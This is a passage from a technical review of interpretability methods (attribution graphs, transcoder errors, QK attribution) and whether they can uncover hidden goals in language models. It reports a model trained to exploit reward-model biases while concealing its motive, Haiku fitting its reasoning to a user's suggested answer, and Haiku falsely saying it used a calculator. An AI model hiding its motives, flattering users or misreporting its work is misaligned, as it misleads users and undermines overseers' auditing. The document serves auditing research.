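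One layer after the change, the effects in the original and local models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The normalised squared error was about 0.4. A cosine similarity of 0.8 implies an error of at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so at this stage the local model gets the size of the effect roughly right but its direction partly wrong. The match gets worse with every layer. The direction drifts gradually, but the size can become very wrong, and more so with larger dictionaries. The team suspects that the fixed normalisation denominators cause this, since the original model can rescale its activations after a change and the local one cannot.

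Per-layer transcoders had similar results. The tests support short chains of influence better than long ones, so they are weaker evidence about a goal that acts through many intermediate steps. Like the graphs, they also miss any effect that works by changing attention patterns, because the team fixed those patterns in both models.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that any test based on matching outputs counts two mechanisms as equally faithful if they always give the same output, even if the readable parts of one correspond to nothing in the other. Ameisen and colleagues similarly acknowledge that a transcoder with no error on its training data might still have learned a different function from the MLP's. They partly address this by comparing internal responses to changes, and the moderate similarity they found shows that the worry is justified.

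### What the errors contain

Research on SAEs suggests that their errors are not random noise, which would be a poor place to look for a goal. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) used about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models to test whether each SAE's error could be predicted from the activation it was meant to reconstruct. A linear formula predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE, and between 70% and 95% of the variance in its squared length. Noise unrelated to the activation could not have been predicted this way. The tokens that large SAEs reconstructed poorly were also mostly the same ones that small SAEs did.

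The predictable part of the error shrinks as SAEs get wider, which suggests that it contains features the SAE has not yet learned. The unpredictable part stayed roughly constant in the middle layers when the number of active features was held fixed. New SAEs trained on the unpredictable part had less interpretable features and left more unexplained than those trained on the predictable part (59% against 54%). The difference in reconstruction is small, but together the results suggest that some of the error has a form that sparse features capture badly.

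Making dictionaries larger may therefore not be enough. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the curve that the 2024 study fitted for one layer of Gemma 2 9B. The unexplained share of variance is 0.186 + 2.708 × (number of features)^−0.317. By this formula, increasing the number of features from 16,000 to a million reduces the unexplained share from about 31% to 22%, and no number of features brings it below 18.6%. This lower limit is an extrapolation, and a different kind of dictionary might get below it. The curve also describes SAEs, while the errors in attribution graphs come from transcoders, which can fail to imitate the MLP's computation as well as to represent its activations.

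A large error need not have a large effect on behaviour. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes an SAE whose reconstructions led to slightly better next-token predictions than the original activations, apparently because it discarded information irrelevant to the prediction. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports a similar finding by Braun and colleagues from 2024. An ordinary SAE used 593 features for a high-variance direction, although changing that direction after the first token barely affected the output.

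A component that holds little of the variance can also have a large effect on the model's output, which matters more here. The same survey describes experiments by Gurnee and colleagues (2026) on a small component of a model's concept representations that held only 6% to 7% of their variance. Swapping this component for that of another concept put the other concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when everything else was swapped. The experiments used proprietary models and the survey found no replication, but they are a good reason not to read 11.5% error as 11.5% of the model's behaviour. In another case from the survey, Marks and colleagues traced how a small model makes verbs agree with their subjects. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model, even though the features in the circuit had sensible labels.

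A dictionary's training text also affects what ends up in its errors. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) presents a theory in which training can leave a feature in the error indefinitely if it varies widely while the dictionary's own features are inactive. In the paper's tests of an SAE trained on web text, using other kinds of text, the clearest signs of missing structure came from whitespace in computer code. This fits the scrambled request, which was also far from ordinary text.

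### Attention outputs and their dictionaries

The original graphs have no error nodes for attention layers because, with the attention patterns fixed, a head's output follows exactly from its input. Researchers who want readable features for attention outputs have to train a dictionary on those outputs, which introduces new errors.

Such dictionaries have an unusual difficulty, which Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, traced to the geometry of the outputs. They collected 10 million activation vectors at each of several sites in a model and measured the effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that the vectors really use. It is calculated from the singular values σₖ, which measure how much the vectors spread out along each of a set of perpendicular directions:

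pₖ = σₖ / Σⱼ σⱼ

effective rank = exp(−Σₖ pₖ log pₖ)

Four singular values give an effective rank of 4 if they are equal, and about 2.6 if one has 70% of the total and the others have 10% each. The effective rank was around 60% of the full dimension for attention outputs, and around 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, 39.1% of the dimensions were enough to recover 99% of the prediction performance lost when the attention output was removed. MLP outputs needed 95.3% of their dimensions for the same recovery. The pattern also held in GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 models. The main cause is the output matrix W_O, which compresses the combined output of the heads into fewer directions.

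Dictionaries usually start with random feature directions, and many of these features never activate because attention outputs barely vary in their directions. In an SAE with a million features trained on attention outputs, 87% were dead, meaning that they did not activate once in 10 million tokens. When Wang and colleagues initialised the features inside the subspace that the outputs use and changed the optimiser, fewer than 1% were dead and reconstruction improved. Some of the errors in earlier attention dictionaries therefore came from how they were trained and don't show that attention outputs are unreadable. These dictionaries still describe only what heads write, so they don't explain why heads attend where they do.

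### Errors and a hidden goal

In the 18-layer model, 39% of the influence on the output started at error nodes. That share is easily large enough to include the influence of a goal, but it isn't evidence that the model has one. The model had only been trained to predict text, and the test prompts were extracts from ordinary documents, including patents. The 39% probably comes mostly from rare words, fine distinctions and other details that the transcoder never learned.

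Some goals would be more likely than others to end up in the errors. In the synthetic tests that *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reviews, dictionaries recovered frequently active features better than rare ones. A goal that affected most of a model's replies would be active often, so it would have a fair chance of getting its own features, especially if the dictionary's training data included conversations (as it did for the Haiku transcoder). A goal that became active only under unusual conditions could easily be missed. A goal that changed the activations only slightly could also be missed, because dictionary training penalises squared error, and representing small effects reduces that error very little.

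Error nodes have outgoing edges, so if a goal in the errors strongly activated a later feature, a reader could see that an unexplained input was driving that feature, much as the refusal features were visible in the graph of the scrambled request. In practice, a suspicious error would be hard to tell from the rest, because there are errors at every layer and position. If the goal instead acted on a head's query, through the error terms in the attention score, the original graph would have no edge for that effect.

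Researchers can try to interpret the errors. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) proposes training a second dictionary on what the first failed to reconstruct. This gives researchers a list of candidate features instead of just a number for the missing variance. Each feature still needs an explanation and a check on new text.

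## Attribution graphs of motivated reasoning and of a trained hidden goal

Despite these gaps, researchers have already used attribution graphs to look for goals. The closest cases are in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*. The paper traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku fitted a calculation to an answer that a user had suggested, and how another model acted on a goal that its developers had trained it to conceal. Both attempts succeeded, but the team estimates that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried.

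### A calculation that ran backwards

Models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A chain of thought is unfaithful if it doesn't reflect the computation that produced the answer. Lindsey and colleagues compared three examples. In one, Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph shows it computing the square root of 64, which matches the steps it wrote.

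The other two examples required the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku can't calculate directly. In one of them it wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had no access to one. The graph shows no sign of a real calculation, so the number was probably a guess. The team could not rule out a computation that the graph missed, such as a bias towards values near 1 or −1, which are the most likely cosines of a random number.

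In the remaining example, the user wrote that they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The problem involved multiplying a cosine by 5, and Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives exactly 4. In the graph, features for the 4 in the user's message and for the coming multiplication by 5 lead to features for 4 divided by 5, which promote an 8 as the next digit. The model had derived the cosine from the answer, although its written steps presented the answer as following from the cosine. The true value is about 0.76 if the angle is in radians, so a reader who checked the arithmetic might have put the difference down to rounding.

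The team tested this account by inhibiting groups of features, using the same sign reversal as in the acronym tests. Inhibiting any group weakened the groups that came after it. Inhibiting the features for 4 divided by 5 or for writing an 8 made answers beginning with 8 less likely. Inhibiting the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the answer away from 0.8. The effects on the answer are better evidence than the effects between features, because the method guarantees that some of the latter agree with the graph.

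The team then changed the answer that the user suggested. In the cosine problem, Haiku consistently wrote a chain of thought that ended at the new suggestion. In the square-root problem, it always found that the square root of 64 is 8 and finished with the correct answer, sometimes after second-guessing. This test strongly supports the graphs because the model ran normally, with no transcoder and no fixed attention, and its behaviour on new prompts matched what the graphs implied.

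### Why the model used the hint

The graph takes as given that some heads attended to the user's 4. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs don't show why the model attended to the hint at all. They guess that features related to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, or to the use of hints might be involved.

Whether this counts as a goal depends on why Haiku used the hint. Haiku might have favoured the hint because it came from the user. It might habitually use any number on offer when it can't do the calculation. Or some heads might attend to a stated answer whenever the model is about to write one. All three would produce the same edges from the 4, and in each case changing the hint would change Haiku's answer. Only the first resembles a goal of pleasing the user.

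The square-root problem also contained a suggested answer, but Haiku didn't follow it. This fits a fallback habit slightly better than a strong preference for agreement, though a weak preference would fit too. It is unclear whether the heads failed to copy the hint in that problem, or copied it and later layers overrode it. Prompts that attributed the same number to a stranger, or marked it as probably wrong, could help separate these explanations without a graph. Finding the cause inside the model is harder, since it could be in any of the places described earlier, from an active feature at the final position to a fixed preference in a head's weights.

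Another case in the same paper shows how much holding attention fixed can distort a conclusion. The prompt hid the word "bomb" in the initials of four words and asked how to make one. Haiku spelled out the word and began to comply, then started its next sentence with "However" and refused. In the graph, features for harmful requests and features for the start of a new sentence together promoted "However".

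The team set the new-sentence features to zero. With attention patterns fixed, Haiku mostly stopped writing "However" and refused directly. When the patterns could change, it kept complying. A researcher who ran only the fixed-pattern test would have wrongly concluded that the refusal didn't need these features. The team also activated a bomb-making feature on the word Haiku had just spelled out, and this could make it refuse immediately, but only if the attention patterns could change.

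This is a real counterpart to the invented "please the user" feature, because a feature's main effect on an important decision ran through attention. Unlike the invented feature, the new-sentence features also had ordinary edges, so the researchers could see them in the graph and knew to test them.

### A model trained to please reward models

Reward models, which score a language model's replies during training, can have biases. Sam Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit such biases and hide that it was doing so. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), the model learned 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, for example that they rate recipes higher for including chocolate, even where chocolate is inappropriate.

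The model's training text included documents about a fictional Oxford study that described the biases. Further training taught it to act on some of them and penalised it for mentioning them, so it hid its motives when asked. It also became more likely to act on biases it had only read about, and on new ones described in a prompt. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that it had learned a general strategy of pleasing reward models. There is good reason to call this a goal, because the model used the same criterion to choose different content in many situations.

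The team trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features on this model, using only pretraining text. This included the documents about the fictional study but no dialogues or examples of biased replies. In this text, one feature was active almost only where a document mentioned the study or the biases. The researchers then tested the feature on 100 short questions and statements. It was active in all 100 when they labelled the speakers "Human" and "Assistant", but in only one without the labels. That one was a request for a poem, and one of the biases concerns poems.

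Five more features behaved similarly, although the texts that activated them most were harder to interpret. They were active in 19% to 100% of the dialogues and in at most 3% of the unlabelled texts. The team suspects that the later training had linked the idea of reward-model biases to the Assistant character as a whole. In the graphs for two of the behaviours below, the bias features got their input mainly from features for dialogue and for AI, which fits that explanation.

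Lindsey and colleagues built graphs for three biased replies and then inhibited the bias features:

| Behaviour | Trained directly? | Normal | Bias features inhibited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a rhyme about the poem just written | No | about 48% | about 12% |
| Advising the user to call 9-1-1 after a question about law schools | No | 42% | 6% |
| Urging the user to vote after the same question | Yes | 56% | 0% |
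| Naming chocolate as the best ingredient for soup | Yes | "Chocolate" | "Vegetables" |

The law-school figures come from 50 sampled replies, so 9-1-1 advice fell from 21 replies to 3 and voting advice from 28 to none. The samples are small, but drops this large are unlikely to be chance. In the graph, the bias features and legal features together activated features that promote phrases such as "by the way". They also activated features for reporting emergencies and for civic engagement, which correspond to the two kinds of advice. The graph for the poem has a similar structure, with poetry features in place of the legal ones.

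In the chocolate case, by contrast, the bias features promoted "chocolate" only weakly, both directly and through features for baking ingredients. Stronger paths bypassed the bias features and ran from features that are active in recipes of any kind, such as features for herbs. The team suggests that training hardwired a preference for chocolate in any cooking context. Inhibiting the bias features still changed the answer, so a path with a small share of the influence can decide between close alternatives.

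An auditor who began with the chocolate answer would have found mostly cooking features and might have stopped there. If training rewards a behaviour often enough, the model can come to produce it without relying much on its representation of the goal that the behaviour serves. The goal may then be easiest to see in behaviours that training never rewarded directly, such as the advice to call 9-1-1.

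### How far the result carries over to other goals

In this model, the goal appeared in the graph as a readable feature with ordinary outgoing edges, but the graphs can't show whether it also acted through attention. Before the model could add its advice to the list of law schools, some attention heads had to move information about the topic to the position where the new paragraph began. The graph includes that information, but it doesn't show whether the bias features made those heads attend to topics that matched a bias. If they did, the graph understates the goal's influence. The inhibition results can't settle this, because a test that lets attention change mixes the goal's effects through attention with its other effects, and a test that holds attention fixed leaves out the effects through attention.

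The method also benefited from training documents that described the biases explicitly, which gave the transcoder many chances to learn a feature for them. A goal that developed through trial and error in later training might have no such description, and the transcoder might split it into many features or leave it in the errors. It also helped that the team knew the goal before it started looking. On the other hand, although the transcoder was not trained on any dialogues, its feature for the biases was active in all of them, so a dictionary can detect a concept in unfamiliar contexts.

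Lindsey and colleagues suggest looking for features that are tied to the dialogue format whatever the conversation is about, which doesn't require knowing the goal. This would have found the bias feature, but presumably also many harmless features related to how an assistant behaves, and someone would have to recognise the suspicious one among them. A hundred ordinary questions would not reveal a goal that is active only in rare circumstances.

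This goal could also be found without a graph. *Diff Mining* recovered many of the biases from differences in logits. Tokens such as "Kotlin" (a programming language in one of the biases) and "chocolate" stood out, as did "AI", which reflects the theme that all 52 biases share. Because the training clearly affected the model's outputs, this case is a fairly easy test for any method of finding hidden goals.

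Lindsey and colleagues are cautious about using their method in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptable. They write that if the method found no problem, this would be only a "very modest update" against the hypothesis that the model is dangerous, because there would be a significant chance that they had missed one.

A clean result, in which the method finds no dangerous goal, may be only weak evidence that a model has none. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous goal, and that the method never raises a false alarm. If the method finds a dangerous goal one time in four, a clean result lowers the chance from 10% to 0.075 / (0.075 + 0.9), or about 7.7%. If it finds one nine times in ten, the chance falls to about 1.1%. Nobody has measured the real detection rate, and the team's success with a quarter of its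 prompts is not an estimate of it.

Besides attention patterns and errors, a graph can miss a mechanism because it includes only active features. By default, it can't show that something suppressed a feature that would otherwise have caused a refusal. When Haiku had spelled out "bomb" but had not yet refused, the graph didn't explain why the refusal features had stayed mostly inactive.

### Detecting unfaithful reasoning automatically

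Lindsey and colleagues had a good idea of what they would find in the cosine problem before they built its graph. They therefore asked whether unfaithful reasoning leaves a signature similar enough across prompts for a classifier to learn. Several later projects have trained such classifiers.

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes a method called CRV, which builds a graph for each step of a chain of thought. The nodes are tokens, transcoder features and logits, with no nodes for errors. A classifier uses properties of the graphs to classify the reasoning as correct or incorrect. But correct reasoning can still be unfaithful, as in the cosine problem, because a model can write valid steps that it didn't use to get the answer.

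Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, aim at faithfulness itself. Their detector, CIE-Scorer, works on Llama 3.1 8B and compares two representations of each chain of thought:

1. In each sentence it selects a few tokens, favouring those where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed the rest of the sentence and what followed.
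2. It builds a small attribution graph from the selected tokens, and a neural network turns this graph into a vector. The vectors for all the sentences represent the internal computation.
3. It averages the model's activations at layer 15 over each sentence, which gives a second series of vectors that represents the written text.
4. It links the sentences in each series according to their order and similarity, and measures how badly the two sets of linked sentences match. A large mismatch counts as a sign of unfaithful reasoning.

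The detector, CIE-Scorer, learns from chains of thought that people have labelled as faithful or unfaithful. Its accuracy ranged from 69% to 78% on four sets of questions, about logic, facts, mathematics and biology, and averaged 75.5%, compared with 64.5% for a language model that judged the written text alone. CRV reached 68% on facts and 63% on mathematics, and ran out of memory on the other two sets. On the logic questions, CIE-Scorer's gain over the language model was smaller than the accuracy suggests. Its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 60.8, compared with 59.4 for the language model.

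The attribution graphs seem to help, since average accuracy fell to 65.5% when Shen and colleagues removed the network that encodes them. The researchers also looked separately at reasoning written to justify an answer that was already fixed, like Haiku's reasoning about the cosine. Such reasoning correlated more strongly with a mismatch in the content of sentences (0.58) than with a mismatch in the links between them (0.22).

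Evidence for a general signature is mixed. A detector trained on biology questions did about as well on logic questions as one trained on logic. But when the training or test questions were mathematical, most detectors scored less than half the F1 of one trained on the test subject. The labels are also a weakness, because people assigned them based on signs they could observe, so the detectors learned to reproduce human judgments. If the judges couldn't tell that a chain of thought concealed its real cause, they would have labeled it faithful.

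Fixed attention limits these detectors less than one might expect, because every edge between positions includes an attention weight. When heads attend to unusual places, the edges change, and a classifier can learn from the change without an explanation of why the heads attended there. A more serious problem for CIE-Scorer is that, to save memory, its graphs include features only on the selected tokens of the sentence under study, so they would leave out the features on the user's message. In the cosine problem, the graph would be missing the edges from the user's 4, which were its most revealing part.

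*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that answer questions from retrieved documents. It reports that correct answers tend to have deeper and better-connected attribution graphs, while unfaithful answers have fragmented ones. It also trains a neural network to distinguish the two kinds of answer by the structure of their graphs. Much of the model's task here is choosing what to attend to, since it has to pick out the relevant passages. A fragmented graph might be a sign that the model failed to use those passages, but it would not show why.

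### Planning and the choice of where to look

Work on planning shows more closely how a target inside a model can affect attention. Hanna and Ameisen say a model is doing latent planning if its internal representation of a later word or idea causes it both to produce that word or idea and to write earlier text that suits it. The cosine case fits this definition well, because the 4 led to both the final answer of 4 and the 0.8 before it. So does a couplet in which Haiku had to find a rhyme for "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break before the second line, and when Lindsey and colleagues inhibited them, Haiku wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

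Hanna and Ameisen tested their Qwen 3 models on similar couplets. The larger models also stored information about the rhyme at the end of the first line. When the researchers replaced this with information about a different rhyme, these models used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, while they succeeded at ordinary rhyming about 60% of the time. But the words before the rhyme didn't suit the new ending any better than the original words did, so there was little sign that the models chose those words to lead up to the rhyme.

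These models use attention to retrieve the rhyme. Near the end of the second line, features for approaching the end of a line of poetry become active. They make heads attend to the end of the first line, where end-of-line features are active, and the heads bring back the sound of the rhyme. The graph can't show what made the heads attend there, so Hanna and Ameisen ran separate interventions. They reversed the sign of the end-of-line features at the end of the first line and multiplied them by five. All but the smallest model then rhymed less than 20% of the time on couplets that they had all rhymed before, and the text stayed fluent. Strongly suppressing the features for an approaching line end also prevented most rhymes.

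The results fit a criterion that combines a readable feature in the query with one in the key. The researchers infer that the end-of-line features probably work through the keys, but the test would also have changed anything else those features do at that position. The criterion was also easy to guess, because rhyming two lines requires looking at the end of the first. A hidden goal may not require looking anywhere so obvious.

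Another difficulty with hidden goals, which Hanna and Ameisen discuss, is that there may be no single token, like the 8 in 0.8, from which to start tracing. They propose starting instead from a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a broader action, such as refusing a request or making a certain suggestion. Researchers would first have to find that direction, for instance by comparing activations when the model does and does not take the action.

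## Explaining attention scores by pairs of features

Hanna and Ameisen knew which features to suppress in their rhyming experiments because a rhyme obviously depends on the end of the previous line. In most cases, it is harder to guess which features determine where a model attends. In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic published QK attribution, which lists candidates by splitting the attention score for two positions into contributions from pairs of features, one at each position, and ranking the pairs by size.

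*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) had already divided scores this way in Othello-GPT, a small model that predicts moves in the board game Othello. An online post, *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, proposed learning a mask that removes the many feature pairs that contribute only noise. Kamath and colleagues connected the scores to attribution graphs. Some connection like this is needed because a 20-token prompt has 210 pairs of positions, so a model with 200 heads computes 42,000 attention scores for it, most of which have little to do with the answer.

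### From an edge to a pair of features

The method has four steps:

1. Train an SAE on the residual stream at every layer, which gives a list of active features for each position and layer.
2. Build an attribution graph with these features as nodes and with edges only between neighbouring layers.
3. For each edge that connects two positions, calculate how much of it each attention head carried.
4. For the heads that carried the most, expand the attention score between the two positions into its terms and sort them by size.

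A researcher can then read the labels of the features in the pairs that contribute most to the score, or add up the contributions of all the pairs that share a feature to get that feature's total contribution.

The amount in the third step is the head loading. Take a source feature s at position j and a target feature t at position i in the next layer. If aₛ and aₜ are their activations, and vₛ and vₜ the directions that the SAE writes for them, the loading of head h is

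loadingₕ(s → t) = aₛ aₜ (vₜᵀ W_Oʰ W_Vʰ vₛ) Aʰᵢⱼ

The loadings of all heads in the layer add up to the part of the edge that runs through attention. The rest runs through the MLP or passes along the residual stream unchanged. Suppose the activations are 4 and 2, and two heads both have a value of 0.5 for the term in brackets. If one head puts a weight of 0.9 on the source position and the other a weight of 0.1, their loadings are 3.6 and 0.4. The original graphs would contain only the total of 4. With the loadings, a researcher knows to examine the first head's score.

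Unlike the formula for edges in the original graphs, this one includes the target's activation and uses the direction the target writes instead of the one it reads. A transcoder's reading weights have a causal role because they are part of the replacement model. An SAE's reading weights only help researchers infer which features are active, so Kamath and colleagues ignore them here.

The formula requires each edge to cross a single layer, since the number of possible routes through heads grows exponentially with every extra layer. Kamath and colleagues tried three ways of placing readable features between layers, so that no route between two features includes more than one head:

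- multi-token transcoders, which replace attention layers with features that the heads carry between positions
- SAEs on the output of every attention layer, alongside the usual transcoders for MLPs
- SAEs on the residual stream at every layer

The method uses SAEs on the residual stream because they rebuild the whole vector afresh at each layer. The other two options rebuild what each layer adds to the residual stream, and their errors accumulate from layer to layer until error nodes dominate the graph.

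The new graphs explain more about attention than the original ones, but they are less reliable about MLPs because effects through MLPs are no longer linear. A transcoder replaces the MLP with features whose inputs add up, whereas the new graphs keep the original MLP between one set of features and the next. Kamath and colleagues estimate its effects from gradients, the slopes of the MLP's response at its current input, which can be misleading. Suppose a neuron passes on its input when the input is positive and otherwise outputs zero. One feature contributes 4 to the input and another −3, so the output is 1. The slope there is 1, so this method attributes 4 to the first feature, although removing that feature would lower the output by only 1. The team acknowledges that such attributions may be hard to interpret or may hold only for the prompt being studied.

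### Copying a name

The original graph for the Aunt Sally prompt did not explain why the model attended to "Sally". Researchers already knew that many models do this kind of copying with induction heads. This requires something to mark "Sally" as the word after "Aunt" and a later head to find the mark.

QK attribution revealed features for both steps. Nearly all the strong edges from the first "Aunt" to "Sally" ran through the same few heads, where query-side features for first names interacted with key-side features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." The heads therefore attended from a name to the title before it, and activated features at "Sally" representing that the previous word was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", another small group of heads carried the name to the answer. Names in general raised these heads' scores, and names of aunts and uncles raised them further.

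Kamath and colleagues tested the second step by scaling down the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" only where the selected heads compute their attention scores, leaving the information that the heads could move from "Sally" unchanged. The model stopped copying and predicted generic aunt names instead. This test isolates the effect of the attention scores, whereas ordinary suppression of the same features could also change the information the heads move.

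The result applies to a group of heads rather than any single one, because the team had to steer 3% to 10% of all heads to get it. When they froze the other heads' attention patterns, they needed fewer than half as many.

A longer name, Aunt Mary Sue, shows how several criteria can work in parallel. When the text breaks off at a second "Aunt Mary", Haiku writes "Sue". On the query side, features for "Mary" interacted with key features for a word that follows "Mary". Separately, features for the names of aunts and uncles interacted with features of the same kind on the other side. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with the name of an aunt, contributed little. The pattern of interactions therefore looks like the first of these tables and not like the second (the numbers are invented):

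| Query feature | Key: word after "Mary" | Key: name of an aunt or uncle |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 2 | 0 |
| Name of an aunt or uncle | 0 | 2 |

| Query feature | Key: word after "Mary" | Key: name of an aunt or uncle |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 2 | 2 |
| Name of an aunt or uncle | 2 | 2 |

A head that compared only one direction on each side could produce the second table but not the first, so the real interactions have a rank of at least two. Kamath and colleagues say that even this picture is a dramatic oversimplification, because several other kinds of pairs also contributed. There may therefore be no single reason why a head attended to a word. If a goal supplied one of these contributions, it would be one of many, and perhaps not a large one.

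### Opposites

When prompted in French with "The opposite of 'small' is", Haiku answers "grand" ("big"). The original graph had edges from features for smallness to features for largeness, but did not show how the meaning was reversed. The team had guessed that some attention heads turn a meaning into its opposite, but could not test this.

Head loadings showed that a limited set of heads carried the edges from "small" to "large". The QK attributions pointed to "opposite" features on the query side and adjective features on the key side. Inhibiting the "opposite" features in the query made "grand" much less likely, and the model began to predict "petit" itself or near-synonyms such as "peu" and "faible". Inhibiting the adjective features in the key had a similar but smaller effect. The "opposite" features therefore work like an instruction that makes the reversing heads attend to the word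 to reverse. This is a harmless example of the concern about goals, where something at the final position determines which heads act on which words.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* examined an English version of the task in a model retrained to use fewer attention connections. Five parallel key–query pairs in late layers carried 80% of the attribution between the features for "large" and the answer "small". The results agree only partly with those of Kamath and colleagues, although the paper describes them as agreeing. In the retrained model, features for "opposite" affected mainly the keys, and the queries depended mostly on features for bracketed words. The reversal passes through few heads in both models, but the roles of query and key seem to differ.

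### The correct answer to a multiple-choice question

The original graph for the question about the end of World War II did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. Inspired by earlier work on other models, Kamath and colleagues suspected a chain of four steps:

1. Attention heads copy the letter B from the option's label to the tokens of "1945".
2. A "correct answer" feature becomes active on those tokens.
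3. At the final position, a query feature interacts with the "correct answer" feature, so a head attends to "1945" and brings back the letter B.
4. This makes later heads attend to the label B itself.

The QK attributions supported the third step, which the original graph could not represent. The edges to the answer ran through a fairly small group of heads. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) later described the interaction as a match between a query feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question and the key feature for a correct answer. To test this mechanism, the team weakened the "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B, on the key side only. In two other versions of the experiment, they also strengthened these features on option A or option C. They report that the experiments validated the mechanism.

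Evidence from other models also suggests that the choice happens in attention. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) replaced internal activations in several models and traced the choice of a particular answer symbol to the attention in a few middle layers. *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) used the interaction between queries and keys in certain "select-and-copy" heads to measure which option a model favours, since a model may represent the correct answer internally but still fail to write the right letter. If that works, some heads' scores contain information about the model's choice that its reply doesn't.

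Part of the score in Haiku did not depend on any query feature. The SAE's bias on the query side also interacted positively with the "correct answer" features, so these heads always tend to attend to correct answers, and the query feature for multiple-choice questions only strengthens this tendency. The heads that copy names showed the same kind of tendency towards names in general.

For a given head, the interaction between the bias and a key feature, bᵀ M vₗ, is the same in every text. Suppose it is 0.3 for a "correct answer" feature with an activation of 4. The bias then adds 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 to the score. If a multiple-choice query feature with an activation of 3 has an interaction of 0.2 with the same key feature, it adds another 3 × 4 × 0.2 = 2.4. In ordinary text, the correct answer gets about 3.3 times as much attention as a position whose score is otherwise the same. When the model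 has to choose an option, the ratio is about 37.

Such a preference is the clearest example so far of a selection criterion that no feature at the query position represents. Searching the final position for the cause of the head's preference for correct answers would turn up only the multiple-choice feature, and suppressing that feature would leave the preference in place. QK attribution exposes the preference because the ranked list includes terms that involve the bias. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* recommends examining these terms, as the head's default behaviour, before features specific to the text. The key hubs that Liu and Deng found, which receive attention from many different queries, are good candidates for preferences of this kind.

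However, the split between the bias and the features depends on the dictionary, because the bias describes what is typical of the SAE's training text. Something that is active in every conversation but rare in web pages would probably become a feature if the SAE trained mostly on web pages, and part of the bias if it trained mostly on conversations.

The trace also does not explain how the model knew that 1945 was correct, which is the most interesting question. The "correct answer" features received input from features for 1945 as the year the war ended, and from features for the end of the war in the question. Error nodes hid the inputs from other positions, so the team could not follow the computation further.

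The online post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* disputes the importance of "correct answer" features. It points out that a model reads from left to right, so a feature on an option's tokens can mark that option as correct only if the question comes first. Some questions cause the same problem even in that order. If the question is which of two hands wins at rock-paper-scissors, the model can't tell whether the first option is right until it reads the second.

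The post's author tested three Llama 3 set-ups that scored at least 90% whether the question or the options came first. For example, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct answered 98.6% of a set of easy science questions correctly with the question first and 91.8% with the options first. In each set-up, the heads responsible for 80% of the direct effect on the correct answer were nearly the same in both orders. The author concludes that some other mechanism must be mainly responsible for the correct answers.

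However, the author accepts that the same heads could respond to different features in the two orders. They could attend to an option because it is marked as correct when the question comes first, but match information about the question in the query with the option's content when the options come first. A list of heads can't distinguish these possibilities, but QK attributions for both kinds of prompt could. Haiku read the question first, so the objection limits how far the Haiku result generalises but doesn't contradict it.

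### Agreement and disagreement

Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. The researchers found no clear evidence that Haiku recalls the colour of bananas and then compares it with the colour in the question, which is how they had expected it to work.

The "Yes" traced back through a "correct answer" feature to a feature for plausible properties of things, and the "No" traced back through a feature for false statements to one for discordant statements. Both paths then led to features on the word "banana", most of them general noun features. An original attribution graph would have stopped at these features, which varied somewhat between the prompts but not in a way that explained why one set should signal a plausible property and the other a discordant one.

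The two cases differed in which heads carried the edges, with concordance heads carrying them for yellow and discordance heads for red. Both groups attended from the colour word to "banana". Features for yellow and for bananas together raised the score in the concordance heads and lowered it in the discordance heads, while features for red and for bananas did the reverse. The concordance heads then turned the information from "banana" into a plausibility feature at the colour word, and the discordance heads turned it into a discordance feature.

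The same heads seem to check arithmetic. Haiku says "Yes" when asked whether 18 + 5 = 23 and "No" when asked whether 18 + 6 = 23. At "23", features for numbers that increase in steps of 5 interacted with features for the second number in the sum. The interaction favoured the concordance heads when that number was 5 and the discordance heads when it was 6. Here too the team saw no clear sign that the model worked out the sum before comparing it with 23.

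In the banana prompt, the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in the queries of both groups of heads. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana" and the discordance heads attended more, and moderate steering was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". Scaling up the output of a single head from either group could also reverse an answer, and combining several heads had a stronger effect. Turning a "No" into a "Yes" through the concordance heads took more steering than turning a "Yes" into a "No" through the discordance heads. The team suggests that several concordance heads each check a different aspect of a statement and that one clear mismatch is enough for a "No", just as a person can reject 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 without doing the multiplication.

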